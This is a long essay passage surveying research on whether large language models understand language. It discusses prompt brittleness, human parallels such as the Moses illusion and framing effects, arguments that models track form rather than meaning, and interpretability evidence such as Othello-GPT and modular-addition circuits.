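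The study may understate how easily wording sways people, since some participants may have stopped reading the instruction after a few texts. It also concerns judgements on which people often disagree anyway. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that a model's labels generally vary more with the prompt on texts on which human coders disagree, although this depends on the model. The models in Li and colleagues' study are old, but *Brittlebench* (2026) still found variation due to the prompt across model sizes and reasoning settings.

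### Coffee, stew and a stove

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) make a closer comparison in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, using questions with right answers. They wrote 433 prompts about everyday events, each with a blank and two possible completions. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say whether Chicago is now north or south of him. The right answer is still north. Replacing Chicago with a painting shouldn't matter, since the request and the right answer stay the same. But on questions about compass directions, people got 64% right with distant landmarks and 58% with nearby objects. Guessing would give 50%.

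The 142 people in the main group got 71% right overall. The researchers also tested 46 models. Gemma-4-12b, the small open model whose answers most resembled people's, got 61%. Its scores across 22 groups of questions correlated at 0.89 with people's, so it generally did worse on the same groups that people did. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 got 90% and 87%, but they resembled people less because they avoided many of the mistakes people made.

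In one question, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and 79% of people correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When the question was about stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% answered correctly. Perhaps they assumed that the stove was mentioned for a reason and that Ali meant to heat the stew. Defenders of language models make the same excuse for models that subtract the small kiwis, and anyone who accepts it for people should accept it for a model that gives the same answer about the stew.

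Carelessness doesn't explain all of these errors. In a second group of 70 people, those who answered a question wrong the first time were about 3.8 times as likely to answer it wrong when they saw it again, and some people wrote justifications of their mistakes.

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause in the models' attention heads, the components through which a network draws on information from earlier tokens. For each scenario, they wrote three variants that changed the relation and therefore the right answer, for instance from north to south, and three that changed only an irrelevant detail, such as a painting to a mountain. They reran the original prompt, replacing one head's activity with its activity on a variant, and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between the two answers. Some heads had a larger effect when the variant changed the relation, and others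 when it changed the detail.

When the researchers switched off the heads most sensitive to details, Gemma-4-12b's answers quickly became much less like people's. Switching off the heads most sensitive to relations reduced the resemblance less than switching off random heads. The researchers found the same difference between the two kinds of head when they combined the results of 15 models. They conclude that the models respond like people because they match patterns, and that everyday human reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching.

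This is fairly good evidence about the models but weaker evidence about people, since nobody intervened on the participants' brains. The claim that people share the mechanism depends on their making similar errors, which can have different causes. Switching off the heads sensitive to details also lowered the models' accuracy more, so general damage may partly explain why the models then resembled people less.

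If Studdiford and Lupyan are right about people, though, it is harder to treat understanding and pattern matching as opposites. It is hard to believe that nearly everyone fails to understand that stew on a table cools, so people who understand something can probably still answer a question about it by resemblance. The study is compatible with this, since Studdiford and Lupyan do not deny that people and models can also represent the abstract structure of a situation.

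### Moses and the surgeon

Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know that the Ark was Noah's. The usual explanation of this Moses illusion is that readers check only whether a word roughly matches what they remember. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gives the example of Snoopy, the cartoon dog. People often miss the mistake when a question calls Snoopy a cat, but are more likely to notice it when the question calls him a mouse.

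*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tested people and language models on 50 new questions of this kind. One was about who designed the Sagrada Familia, "located in Madrid", although the church is in Barcelona. People fell for 64% of the questions and answered 26% correctly. The figures for GPT-3-davinci-003, an early model, were 72% and 18%. ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly. A model's error counted as an illusion only if the model gave the relevant fact correctly when asked separately. The paper describes no such check for people, so some may not have known where the church is.

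The altered surgeon riddle has a similar structure. In the original, a car crash kills a father and injures his son, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. One altered version describes an "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father". In a shared conversation, a chatbot from Mistral AI answered that the surgeon is the boy's mother and that the riddle challenges the assumption that surgeons are male. This single exchange does not show how often models make the mistake.

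In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a familiar answer before the details have any effect. Grzankowski and colleagues propose this parallel but accept that people may be less likely than models to be fooled by the riddle. The model's mistake also looks worse, because the altered riddle states the answer outright, while a reader has to remember who built the Ark to avoid the Moses illusion.

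Neither the Moses illusion nor the framing effect is strictly a case of confusion by a non-semantic feature. Replacing Noah with Moses changes the meaning of the question, and people mistakenly answer as though it hadn't. The Moses illusion therefore shows that people who understand a question can miss a change in its meaning. The framing effect is the better human parallel for a model whose answers change with the form of the prompt.

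### Different confusions

Critics can object that different things confuse people and models. Capital letters are one example. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the categories that were easier for people also tended to be harder for models. Models can also avoid errors that people make. For example, "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to many people until they try to say what it means. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) tested four early models on three language illusions, and none of the models showed them consistently.

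Some of these contrasts may be smaller than they look. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements*, reexamined a comparison in which models had understood less than people. They argue that it overestimated the people and underestimated the models. People and the weaker models both had particular trouble with questions that invite a reader to infer more than the text strictly says.

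The modest version of the parity argument doesn't require models and people to be confused by the same things. A native speaker reads past a misspelling that stops someone who learned the language from a textbook, though both may understand the sentence once they have read it. What confuses a reader depends partly on how they take in text. But the difference does weaken the stronger claim that we should treat a model's confusion as we treat a person's. If capital letters sway a model and not people, the model's defender can't say that everyone makes that mistake and needs another explanation, such as an auxiliary factor.

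### When someone points out the mistake

Someone who has said "two" will usually see what went wrong when told that the Ark was Noah's, which suggests that she had the knowledge and failed to use it. A model that corrects itself in the same way deserves the same credit. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3-davinci-003 to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions, its correct answers rose from 18% to 54%. That is some evidence of unused knowledge, though the model got a general warning before it answered rather than a correction afterwards. People don't reliably catch their own errors either, as Studdiford and Lupyan found when they asked the same question twice.

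Accepting a correction proves little if the system would accept any correction. DeepSeek R1 once answered 175 because a hint suggested it, so a model that agrees it was wrong may only be deferring to the user. A better test would be to challenge both right and wrong answers and see whether the system changes only the wrong ones. People should take the same test, since they sometimes defer to a confident questioner.

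### Other evidence of understanding

A more serious objection is that we have plenty of other evidence that people understand. The woman who overlooks Moses can retell the story of the flood, explain why there were two of each animal, and recognise the scene in a painting, so one slip is little reason to doubt that she understands it. For a language model, whether there is such evidence is part of the dispute.

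Suppose a certain mistake is twice as likely in a system that doesn't understand as in one that does. The mistake then halves the odds of understanding, whether a person or a model makes it. If the odds that the woman understands were 1,000 to 1, they fall to 500 to 1, and we remain almost certain that she does. If the odds for a model were even, they fall to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. A critic can therefore reach different verdicts on the two without a double standard, because the mistake has the same weight in both cases.

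But this critic is no longer relying on brittleness alone, and has to defend the different starting odds on other grounds.

### The idealized human

Critics may also overestimate human ability. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) calls the habit of measuring other minds against an exaggerated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation". This habit has misled research on animals. Some researchers tested children on a caregiver's lap but chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, then compared the results as though the conditions had been equal.

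Buckner finds something similar in the debate about whether image-recognition networks see anything as we do. The networks confidently labelled images that look like rubbish to people, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a list too, people could guess the networks' labels with high accuracy. People had seemed more sensible partly because they could normally decline to label such images.

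Buckner deliberately leaves language aside, but Millière extends the point to language models. Critics may demand near-perfect accuracy from a model on a grammar test, yet dismiss people's errors on the same test as irrelevant to their competence. The same complaint applies to demanding that the order of a list never affect a model's answer, since reversing the labels shifted the ratings of Li and colleagues' human annotators.

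Buckner's point is a good reply to critics who only imagine how people would do, but not to those who have tested them. An idealized human is a poor standard for models, which should instead be compared with real people given the same prompts under the same conditions. People sometimes do better than the models, as they did with capital letters, and Buckner's point doesn't explain away the difference.

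Some of the models' confusions are not shared by real people. Still, people who clearly understand a request are sometimes confused by its form, so confusion alone doesn't rule out understanding. Shared mistakes don't show that models understand, however, since a system can make the same mistakes as people without having any of their abilities. A program that printed "two" whenever a question mentioned the Ark would reproduce the Moses illusion every time, with no knowledge of Moses, Noah or animals.

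## The claim that models respond to form instead of meaning

A program that prints "two" at every mention of the Ark responds to a word, not to its meaning. Some sceptics regard language models as far more elaborate versions of that program. In their view, even a model's right answers come from the form of the text, which usually correlates with its meaning, and non-semantic features confuse the model when that correlation fails. This argument is stronger than the argument from brittleness, because a defender can't answer it just by pointing to a model's successes.

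### Titus's argument

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, makes a careful case for this view. It has four steps:

1. A system understands language only if the meanings of its internal states help to explain what it does.
2. The placement of words in texts correlates strongly with their meaning, so a system that tracked only placement would still produce text that looks meaningful.
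3. This is enough to explain what language models write, and it is simpler than supposing that they track meaning.
4. So, until there is better evidence, we should conclude that they don't understand.

The first premise is fairly modest. When a woman takes an umbrella because she believes it is raining, the content of her belief helps to explain what she does. Titus requires the same kind of explanation for a machine's behaviour. Even if the machine's parts respond only to numbers, it can meet this requirement if the best explanation of its behaviour mentions what the numbers stand for. Unlike Searle's Chinese room argument, the premise allows that a program could understand, and many defenders of machine understanding could accept it.

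The second premise relies on a distinction between carrying information and using it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree doesn't use them to work out how old it is. Titus's example is Word2Vec, an early program that learns to predict nearby words and represents each word as a list of numbers. Researchers can use these numbers to solve analogies by finding the x for which

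Switzerland − Swiss = Cambodia − x

and looking for the word closest to x, which should be "Cambodian". Two versions of the program got 59% and 64% of puzzles of this type right. Titus thinks that the positions of these words in texts explain the result, and that nothing in the program need function as a representation of nationality.

Even human-like mistakes may be responses to form instead of meaning. In the best-known example of the conjunction fallacy, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Bhatia found that Word2Vec and two similar programs gave the same answer. Titus replies that words like those in Linda's description often appear near the word "feminist", so a program could make the mistake without understanding what a feminist is.

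Brittleness is only additional support for this argument. Titus sets aside the models' many failures and says in a footnote that the statistical explanation also accounts for them better. If the argument is correct, a model that never made a mistake might still not understand.

### Whether prediction can lead to meaning

One reply is that models do things that word statistics can't explain, such as summarising an article. Titus answers that articles contain plenty of clues to their main points, such as the phrase "I will argue that" or the first sentence of a paragraph. ChatGPT's summary of a draft of Titus's paper was poor, and referred to the models under discussion as "Statistical Outcome Models", a term that appears nowhere in the paper.

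This was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now that Alpöge, working with Claude, has produced the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis described earlier. Whether word statistics could explain such a proof depends on what counts as a statistic. Titus includes the probability that a given word comes next. A sceptic can then say that a model tracked these probabilities whenever it writes something correct, so no text it could write would count against the claim that models track only word statistics. A narrower claim, that models track only which words tend to appear near which others, is testable, but it hardly explains a new proof.

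Another reply is that tracking the placement of words is the same as tracking their meaning. Titus objects that this ignores the things words refer to. Someone who notices that tables and chairs are often found together has to recognise tables and chairs, not just the words for them. If tracking words were enough, we would have to say that people's apparent sensitivity to tables was only sensitivity to the word "table".

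Søgaard distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns how expressions relate to one another, from referential semantics, which concerns how they relate to things. He suspects that sceptics such as Titus mean to deny models only referential semantics. Models are too small to memorise all their training text, so they have to infer much of it. To infer that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle, a system must have learned that cars are vehicles. Titus's example of tables and chairs fits Søgaard's reading, but Titus's conclusion is about semantic understanding in general. If Søgaard is right, Titus's argument supports a much weaker claim than that models understand nothing.

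Søgaard's point about memory also casts doubt on the claim that the statistical explanation is simpler. A system that has learned that cars are vehicles can use that fact in many different sentences, while a system that hasn't learned this would need to store many separate facts about which words follow which.

The most direct reply is that models learn to track meaning because it helps them predict text. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that a system trained on strings of words need not represent only strings, just as people who learn a language from sounds don't represent only sounds. They give the example of turning "the man who is tall has left" into a question, which requires moving "has", not the first verb, "is". In an experiment by McCoy and colleagues, networks learned a rule based on word order that fails on such sentences. Ahuja and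 colleagues later trained models on the same data with a different objective, and those models learned the rule based on grammatical structure. So the strings in the training data alone don't determine what a model learns.

Titus claims only that we have no good reason to think models have gained understanding by learning from strings, not that they couldn't. Futrell and Mahowald's reply is therefore more effective against sceptics who call such understanding impossible, though it also makes the statistical explanation harder to treat as the default. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, goes further, arguing that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, which she treats as a potential structure that causally explains what they do. If she is right, models could meet at least part of Titus's condition.

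Titus also considers whether human feedback could have made ChatGPT sensitive to meaning. InstructGPT, a similar model trained on such feedback, scored twice as high as GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. But nearly all the improvement came from replacing wrong answers with replies such as "I have no comment". OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's training had no source of truth. Developers have since trained models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, so this part of the argument applies less well to newer models.

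### Sentence templates tied to subject areas

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested a specific way in which form might stand in for meaning. A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?", for example, consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a participle. If questions about geography often have this template and questions about food rarely do, a model might use the template to guess the subject area. Shaib and colleagues call a template t spuriously predictive of an area d when it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

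P(t | d) ≫ P(t)

They compared five versions of each prompt:

| Version | Example | Template | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Same | Same |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Same | Same |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Same | Changed |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Same | Lost |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Different | Same |

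In their best-known example, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". This is odd, but someone who received that question in a garbled message and had to answer might also guess "France".

The controlled experiment is more informative. The researchers further trained three sizes of OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 sentences that state facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own template. A sentence about a country said that the subject "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the country, and the model had to supply the country's name. They then swapped templates between areas, for example by putting a fact about a country into the template for artistic genres. The scores below are for the versions of OLMo-2 that follow instructions, before and after the swap.

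| Model | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.44 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.75 → 0.63 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.94 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.93 → 0.56 | 0.13 → 0.24 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

The models did about as well with antonyms as with synonyms, so they largely missed the change of meaning. Swapping the templates lowered the scores for exact wording, synonyms and antonyms by 0.37 to 0.54. Because the researchers controlled this stage of training, this drop is good evidence that the models had learned to rely on the templates.

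The models didn't rely on the templates alone. The disfluent prompts had exactly the right template, and the models still scored no more than 0.24 on them. If the sequence of parts of speech had determined the answers, the models would have done as well with random words as with antonyms. The 13B model also scored 0.84 on paraphrases, which had a different template.

Titus's hypothesis fits these results better than a hypothesis about templates alone. Antonyms often appear in the same contexts, as "hot" and "cold" do, but random words don't. A model that tracked the contexts in which words appear might therefore accept antonyms and have trouble with random words. But a careless reader who does understand might do the same, as people do when they accept Moses in place of Noah.

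The experiment also made the templates more useful than they normally are. To avoid giving away the subject area, the researchers used neutral wording that indicated only an association between two things. "Marie Curie has a fundamental association with" could end with her birthplace, her occupation or an award, and only the template showed which ending fit the training data. Even a system that understood every word would have had good reason to use the template. Some of the drop after the swap may therefore reflect a convention that the models were right to learn.

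### Templates in released models

Shaib and colleagues also tested four models without training them further. One task was to classify the sentiment of short texts. With synonyms, OLMo-2-7B's score fell from 0.85 on familiar templates to 0.48 on unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o's fell from 0.69 to 0.36 and GPT-4o-mini's from 1.00 to 0.44, while Llama-4-Maverick's stayed at 0.33.

These drops are much weaker evidence than those in the controlled experiment. The researchers didn't know exactly which templates went with which examples in training, so they counted a template as familiar for an example if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. But a model that fails with one wording will probably fail again with a synonym, whatever the reason for the first failure. At least part of the drop therefore comes from how the researchers sorted the prompts.

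According to the paper, a model that relies on templates should do well within the familiar area even with antonyms and random words. But OLMo-2-7B scored only 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words, compared with 0.85 with synonyms. This is closer to the pattern that the paper associates with reliance on particular words. The released model, unlike the specially trained one, distinguished synonyms from antonyms, though on a different task.

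Some of the other scores are hard for any theory to explain. When GPT-4o had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 0.89 on familiar templates with random words in the instruction but only 0.44 with synonyms. The researchers searched each response for the correct label, so if GPT-4o responded to a garbled instruction by mentioning all three labels, that response may have counted as correct. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, because they couldn't confirm that these models had been trained on the data in question. They did not test models trained to reason.

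### A changed word and a stock solution

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested whether models miss changes in the meaning of programming exercises. They took 50 exercises from LeetCode and had a model change one word at a time, for example "max" to "min". Six models then wrote programs for the altered exercises. The researchers ran these programs on the tests for the original exercises, so a program that passed was probably the standard solution to the original exercise.

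After such a change, 46% of the programs still passed the old tests. The researchers count the other 54% as having responded to the change. When they also replaced the function's descriptive name with a neutral one, only 34% passed. The models had apparently used the name as a clue to the task. With the name in place, 85% of programs passed even after the researchers deleted much of the exercise.

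This shows that models often fall back on a familiar task, but it is less clear evidence that they respond to form instead of meaning, because a function's name also has meaning. If a function is still called "maxProfit" and the description now asks for the minimum, the prompt contradicts itself, and a programmer might well suspect a typing error in the description. More programs failed the old tests once the name was removed, which suggests that the models were using both the name and the description as evidence of what the user wanted.

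Other changes were obscure enough that ignoring them seems reasonable. One exercise asks for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". The researchers changed "characters" to "phonemes" (units of sound) and then to "morphemes" (units of meaning). All six models still split the text at the spaces. It isn't clear what else they should have done, since "non-space morphemes" has no ordinary meaning.

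The biggest limitation, which Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge, is that they had no tests for the altered exercises. Some altered exercises may have had the same solution as the original, so a program that passed the old tests could still be right. A program that failed the old tests might have had a bug, since the models failed around 8–15% of the exercises before any change. The 54% is therefore only a rough measure of how often models noticed the change.

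Newer models also miss changes of meaning, sometimes because they already know the correct meaning. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models judged definitions of technical terms, some of which the researchers had falsified. All the models accepted the same 69 false definitions, and both models that reasoned before answering accepted another 78 that at least one other model rejected. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted an incomplete definition while explaining that pages are loaded "into main memory only when they are referenced", which was the part the researchers had removed. It failed to read the definition closely because it filled in the right meaning, so its mistake is poor evidence that it has access only to form.

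### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis and colleagues, who introduced the term "potemkin understanding", give a different reason to distrust right answers. A good exam works for people because it catches all the ways in which they misunderstand a concept. The same exam works for language models if their possible interpretations of the concept are the same as people's. But if models can misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do, a model might pass with a wrong interpretation that no examiner thought to rule out.

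Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand as people do. This is slightly too strong, because an exam could also work if models misunderstood differently but their misunderstandings led to wrong answers on it. Still, passing a human exam is weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a person, unless we have reason to think the exam would reveal the model's misunderstandings.

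Results on their benchmark, described earlier, varied a good deal between models. When models had to produce an example of a concept they had defined correctly, the failure rate ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL. The researchers also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them separately whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did so only about 1.5% of the time.

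In another test, models answered a question correctly, wrote related questions, answered those, and then graded their own answers. The grades were inconsistent with the answers about 31% of the time. Here o3-mini did no better than average, at 33%, so reasoning models were much more consistent in only one of the two tests.

The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them, so even for people a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding. It also points out that the study has no human comparison group, and that it doubles some of its error rates so that guessing gives a score of 1, which makes the rates look worse. This last complaint is fair for classification, where the published rate of 0.55 means that about 28% of answers were wrong. But the post also halves the 40% error rates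 for producing and editing examples, which the researchers had not doubled.

The objection about students counts against the exam but gives little support to the claim that models understand. A student who can recite the definition of a slant rhyme but can't recognise one doesn't understand slant rhymes, and we should say the same of a model. Textbooks often repeat definitions, so Titus's hypothesis also predicts that models will define concepts better than they apply them.

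A better defence is that some of the tasks require more than understanding the concept. A model might have to write a slant rhyme about friendship that includes dialogue and the word "gravity", or construct a table of payoffs for a game in which no number appears twice. A person who knows the concept might also fail such tasks at the first attempt. Millière and Rathkopf argue that poor performance need not show a lack of competence. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. The examples are convincing, but without a human comparison they don't show how much of the 40% consists of such mistakes.

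Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which a model had to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. Models that passed were only slightly more likely to get ten further questions all correct. But that is a demanding standard, since a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would meet it only 35% of the time.

### Sensitivity to both form and meaning

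Defenders can accept nearly all of these results and still deny that models respond *only* to form. A man who opens a lawyer's letter recognises what kind of letter it is from its stock phrases before he takes in what it says. The phrases usually help him and occasionally mislead him, but he also reads the letter. In OLMo-2, both the template and the words affected the answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* similarly describes models as using a mixture of mechanisms. *Six misconceptions about large language models* concludes that current models have substantial functional understanding within limited domains.

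The two kinds of explanation may not compete. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a simpler explanation makes a mental one superfluous only if the two can't both be true and the simpler one is sufficient by itself. Søgaard adds that a misleading cue can involve meaning. If a model answers "France" to a question about Paris because Paris is a city, it has relied on a shortcut, but it has also used a fact about what "Paris" means.

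However, a defender who attributes every success to meaning and every failure to form has a theory that no answer could refute. Titus's broad notion of statistics has the same problem. To separate the accounts, researchers need to vary form and meaning independently in prompts to a model whose training data they know. They could replace a word with a synonym in some prompts and an antonym in others, choosing two words that are equally common in such sentences. A model that tracks only which words appear together should treat the two alike, while a model that tracks meaning should change its answer only for the antonym.

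A sceptic could still say that the model had picked up on some subtler statistic, so the experiment should also intervene inside the network. Researchers would pick an internal state that they think stands for the meaning of the request, and copy it from one prompt to another:

- If the prompts differ in wording but not in meaning, the answer should stay the same.
- If they have the same template but different meanings, the answer should change to fit the meaning of the prompt that the state came from.

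If the state stands for the template, the results should be reversed. Titus considers this kind of analysis promising but was not convinced by an early example, Geiger and colleagues' study of the older language model BERT. They used a version trained on hand-labelled sentences designed to teach it the structure in question, so the result was weak evidence of what models learn from prediction alone. Titus also requires the explanation based on meaning to do better than one based on word statistics, not merely to fit the results.

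Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment with Ali and the compass directions was a rough version of this test. Some attention heads were more sensitive to relations and others to irrelevant details, which fits the view that models are sensitive to both. But changing the relation also meant changing a word, such as "north" to "south", so the heads that seemed sensitive to relations might have been responding to the word. A stronger test would copy the state into a prompt that expresses the same relation in quite different words, or in another language. If a state copied from an English prompt produced the right change in the answer to a French one, that would be hard to explain by the placement of English words.

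## Understanding some things, or under some prompts, and not others

A language model might understand some things and not others, or understand a question in one wording and not in another. Sceptics and defenders usually argue instead about whether models understand anything at all. Beckmann and Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, hold that a model contains many mechanisms of very different quality. Some amount to understanding, while others are plain memorisation or crude rules of thumb. If so, a brittle answer may reveal a poor mechanism but little about the better ones.

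They start from understanding as a grasp of how things fit together, and distinguish three tiers by what a mechanism connects:

| Tier | What the model connects | What researchers find inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Different descriptions of the same thing | An internal feature |
| States of the world | Things and their properties, in facts that may change | Links between internal features, or a record that the model updates |
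| Principles | Many separate facts, through one rule | A circuit that computes the rule |

### The Golden Gate Bridge

As a network processes a token, each layer's activity is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. An internal feature is a direction in that space that stands for a property or thing. The further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the model represents that property or thing. A layer can hold more internal features than it has units because their directions can overlap slightly, but the overlap makes individual features hard to pick out. Researchers therefore often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a very large set.

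In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used this method on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. To test its sensitivity, they checked whether different references to the bridge activated it. Phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF" did, as did references in other languages and pictures. A feature for bridges in general would also pass that test, so they checked the feature's specificity and found that it was most active only when the text or picture involved this particular bridge. They then tested its causal effect by setting its activation to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model now replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, instead of its usual reply that it had no physical form.

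Beckmann and Queloz count this as conceptual understanding because one internal state unites very different descriptions of the same thing and affects what the model writes. The result is hard to explain if models track only which words appear near which others, since a photograph of a bridge contains no words. But forcing the internal feature far beyond its normal range shows only that it can change the model's answers, not that the model relies on it when someone asks an ordinary question about the bridge. Switching the feature off while the model answers such a question would be a better test. Researchers also dispute how often sparse autoencoders find directions that the model uses.

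### Keeping track of a board

A model with concepts of the bridge and of San Francisco may still not know that the bridge is in San Francisco. Such facts seem to be stored largely in the connections within a network's layers, which let activity in one internal feature increase activity in another. These connections stay fixed after training, so they suit facts that don't change.

The best example for facts that do change is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its training data included neither the rules nor the board. One move in Othello can flip many discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour now occupies a square. Othello-GPT still reliably produced legal moves, even in games with an opening that Li and colleagues had excluded from its training data.

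To find out how, researchers trained probes, which are simple programs that try to read a property off a network's activity. A linear probe computes

w · x + b

where x is the activity and w and b are numbers that the probe has learned. A positive result means that the property is present. Linear probes did badly at reading off which squares were black and which were white. Nanda and colleagues then found that such probes could tell almost perfectly which squares belonged to the player about to move and which to the opponent.

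A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the model's internal states and observe the effect, as Millière and Buckner point out. Both teams did this. When they altered the internal record of a disc, Othello-GPT produced moves that were legal only on the altered board, which is hard to explain unless it was using that record.

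Near the end of a game, however, the model seemed to rely less on its record of the board. Nanda and colleagues suspected that simpler rules of thumb took over once few squares were left. If they are right, the same model tracked the board for most of the game and switched to simpler rules when those were enough.

### From memorised sums to a rule

The third tier requires a circuit, a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. The main example comes from Nanda and colleagues' 2023 work on modular addition. Their toy model, a one-layer network, only added numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113.

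The network first memorised its training examples. It got all of them right but did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. By then it was using the following method:

1. It turned each number into an angle. A full circle stands for 113, so 55 became about 175° and 71 about 226°. The network stored the cosine and sine of each angle.
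2. It added the two angles, α and β, using identities that need only multiplication, addition and subtraction:

   cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

   sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

   The total here is about 401°, which is the same position on the circle as 41°. The network therefore never had to subtract 113.
3. It scored every possible answer by turning back through that answer's angle, γ:

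   score = cos(α + β − γ)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when this leads back to the starting point. The angle for 13 is about 41°, so 13 scored 1.

A cosine is nearly flat around its maximum, so the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 13. The network solved this problem by doing the calculation on five circles at once, with the numbers spaced differently on each. Suppose that on one circle each number lies 28 places further round than the one before it. Then 14 is about a quarter of a turn from 13 and scores only 0.01. On that circle 17 scores 0.998, but on a circle with a spacing of 40 places it scores −0.86. Only the right answer scores 1 on every circle, so it has the highest total when the network adds up the scores.

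Nanda and colleagues checked this at different points in training by disabling only the circuit, and then disabling everything else in the network. The circuit had formed well before accuracy on new sums jumped. The memorised answers that interfered with it faded because the training method penalised large connection strengths, and one compact rule needs fewer of these than a long list of answers.

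Beckmann and Queloz count the result as understanding of a principle, since one procedure replaced many separate facts and also gave the right answer to sums outside the list. A sceptic might object that a pocket calculator also follows a rule. The network learned its rule from examples, while engineers built in the calculator's, but it isn't obvious why this difference should decide which of them understands addition. The toy model also couldn't explain its rule or apply it to a question about the days of the week. It is better treated as evidence of what training can produce than as an example of a system that understands arithmetic.

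Researchers have since found circuits in much larger models, though not all are as tidy. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several mechanisms in parallel. One estimates that the sum is about 92, others compute its last digit, and combining these results gives 95. To break text into lines, the model uses a circuit that detects when a line is nearly full. The circuit rotates an internal representation of the character count, similar to how the toy model rotated its angles.

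### Good and bad mechanisms in one model

Claude's way of adding is typical of language models, which Beckmann and Queloz compare to a gigantic committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work in isolation. Merullo and colleagues found more general evidence for this. They separated the connections that affect a model's predictions on many kinds of text from those that matter only for a few. Removing the second group largely stopped the model from reciting memorised text and answering factual questions from memory, but left its logical reasoning mostly intact.

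Researchers who studied how models judge syllogisms found a circuit that handles logical form correctly, but mechanisms that respond to content can override it. A model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, such as "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions."

An argument about institutions differs in meaning from one about fruit, so this isn't yet a case of confusion by a non-semantic feature. The mixture of mechanisms explains brittleness only if the form of a prompt can also make a model use a shallow mechanism when it has a better one.

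### Whether form can select the mechanism

The clearest example is a simple counting task. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five small models a list that repeats the word "apple" ten times and asked how many times it appears. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8 when the words were separated by spaces, but both correctly answered 10 when they were separated by commas. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 with either separator, and the two larger Qwen models were right with both.

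In each model that failed, a block late in the network produced the wrong number, and disabling that block changed the answer. The block did not have this effect when the list repeated a digit instead of a word. This is good evidence that a superficial pattern, a word repeated with only spaces in between, triggers a crude habit.

Venkatesh also argues that the models had counted correctly before this block overwrote the result, because linear probes could read the right count from earlier layers. This is less certain, since the probe prompts differed only in the length of the list and the probes may have detected how long the prompt was. In Llama-3.2-1B they succeeded from the first layer on, before the network had done much computation. Llama-3.2-3B's answers to the list with commas are better evidence that it can count, especially since it also answered correctly when a banana replaced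 one of the apples. But they don't show that it was counting when the list had spaces instead.

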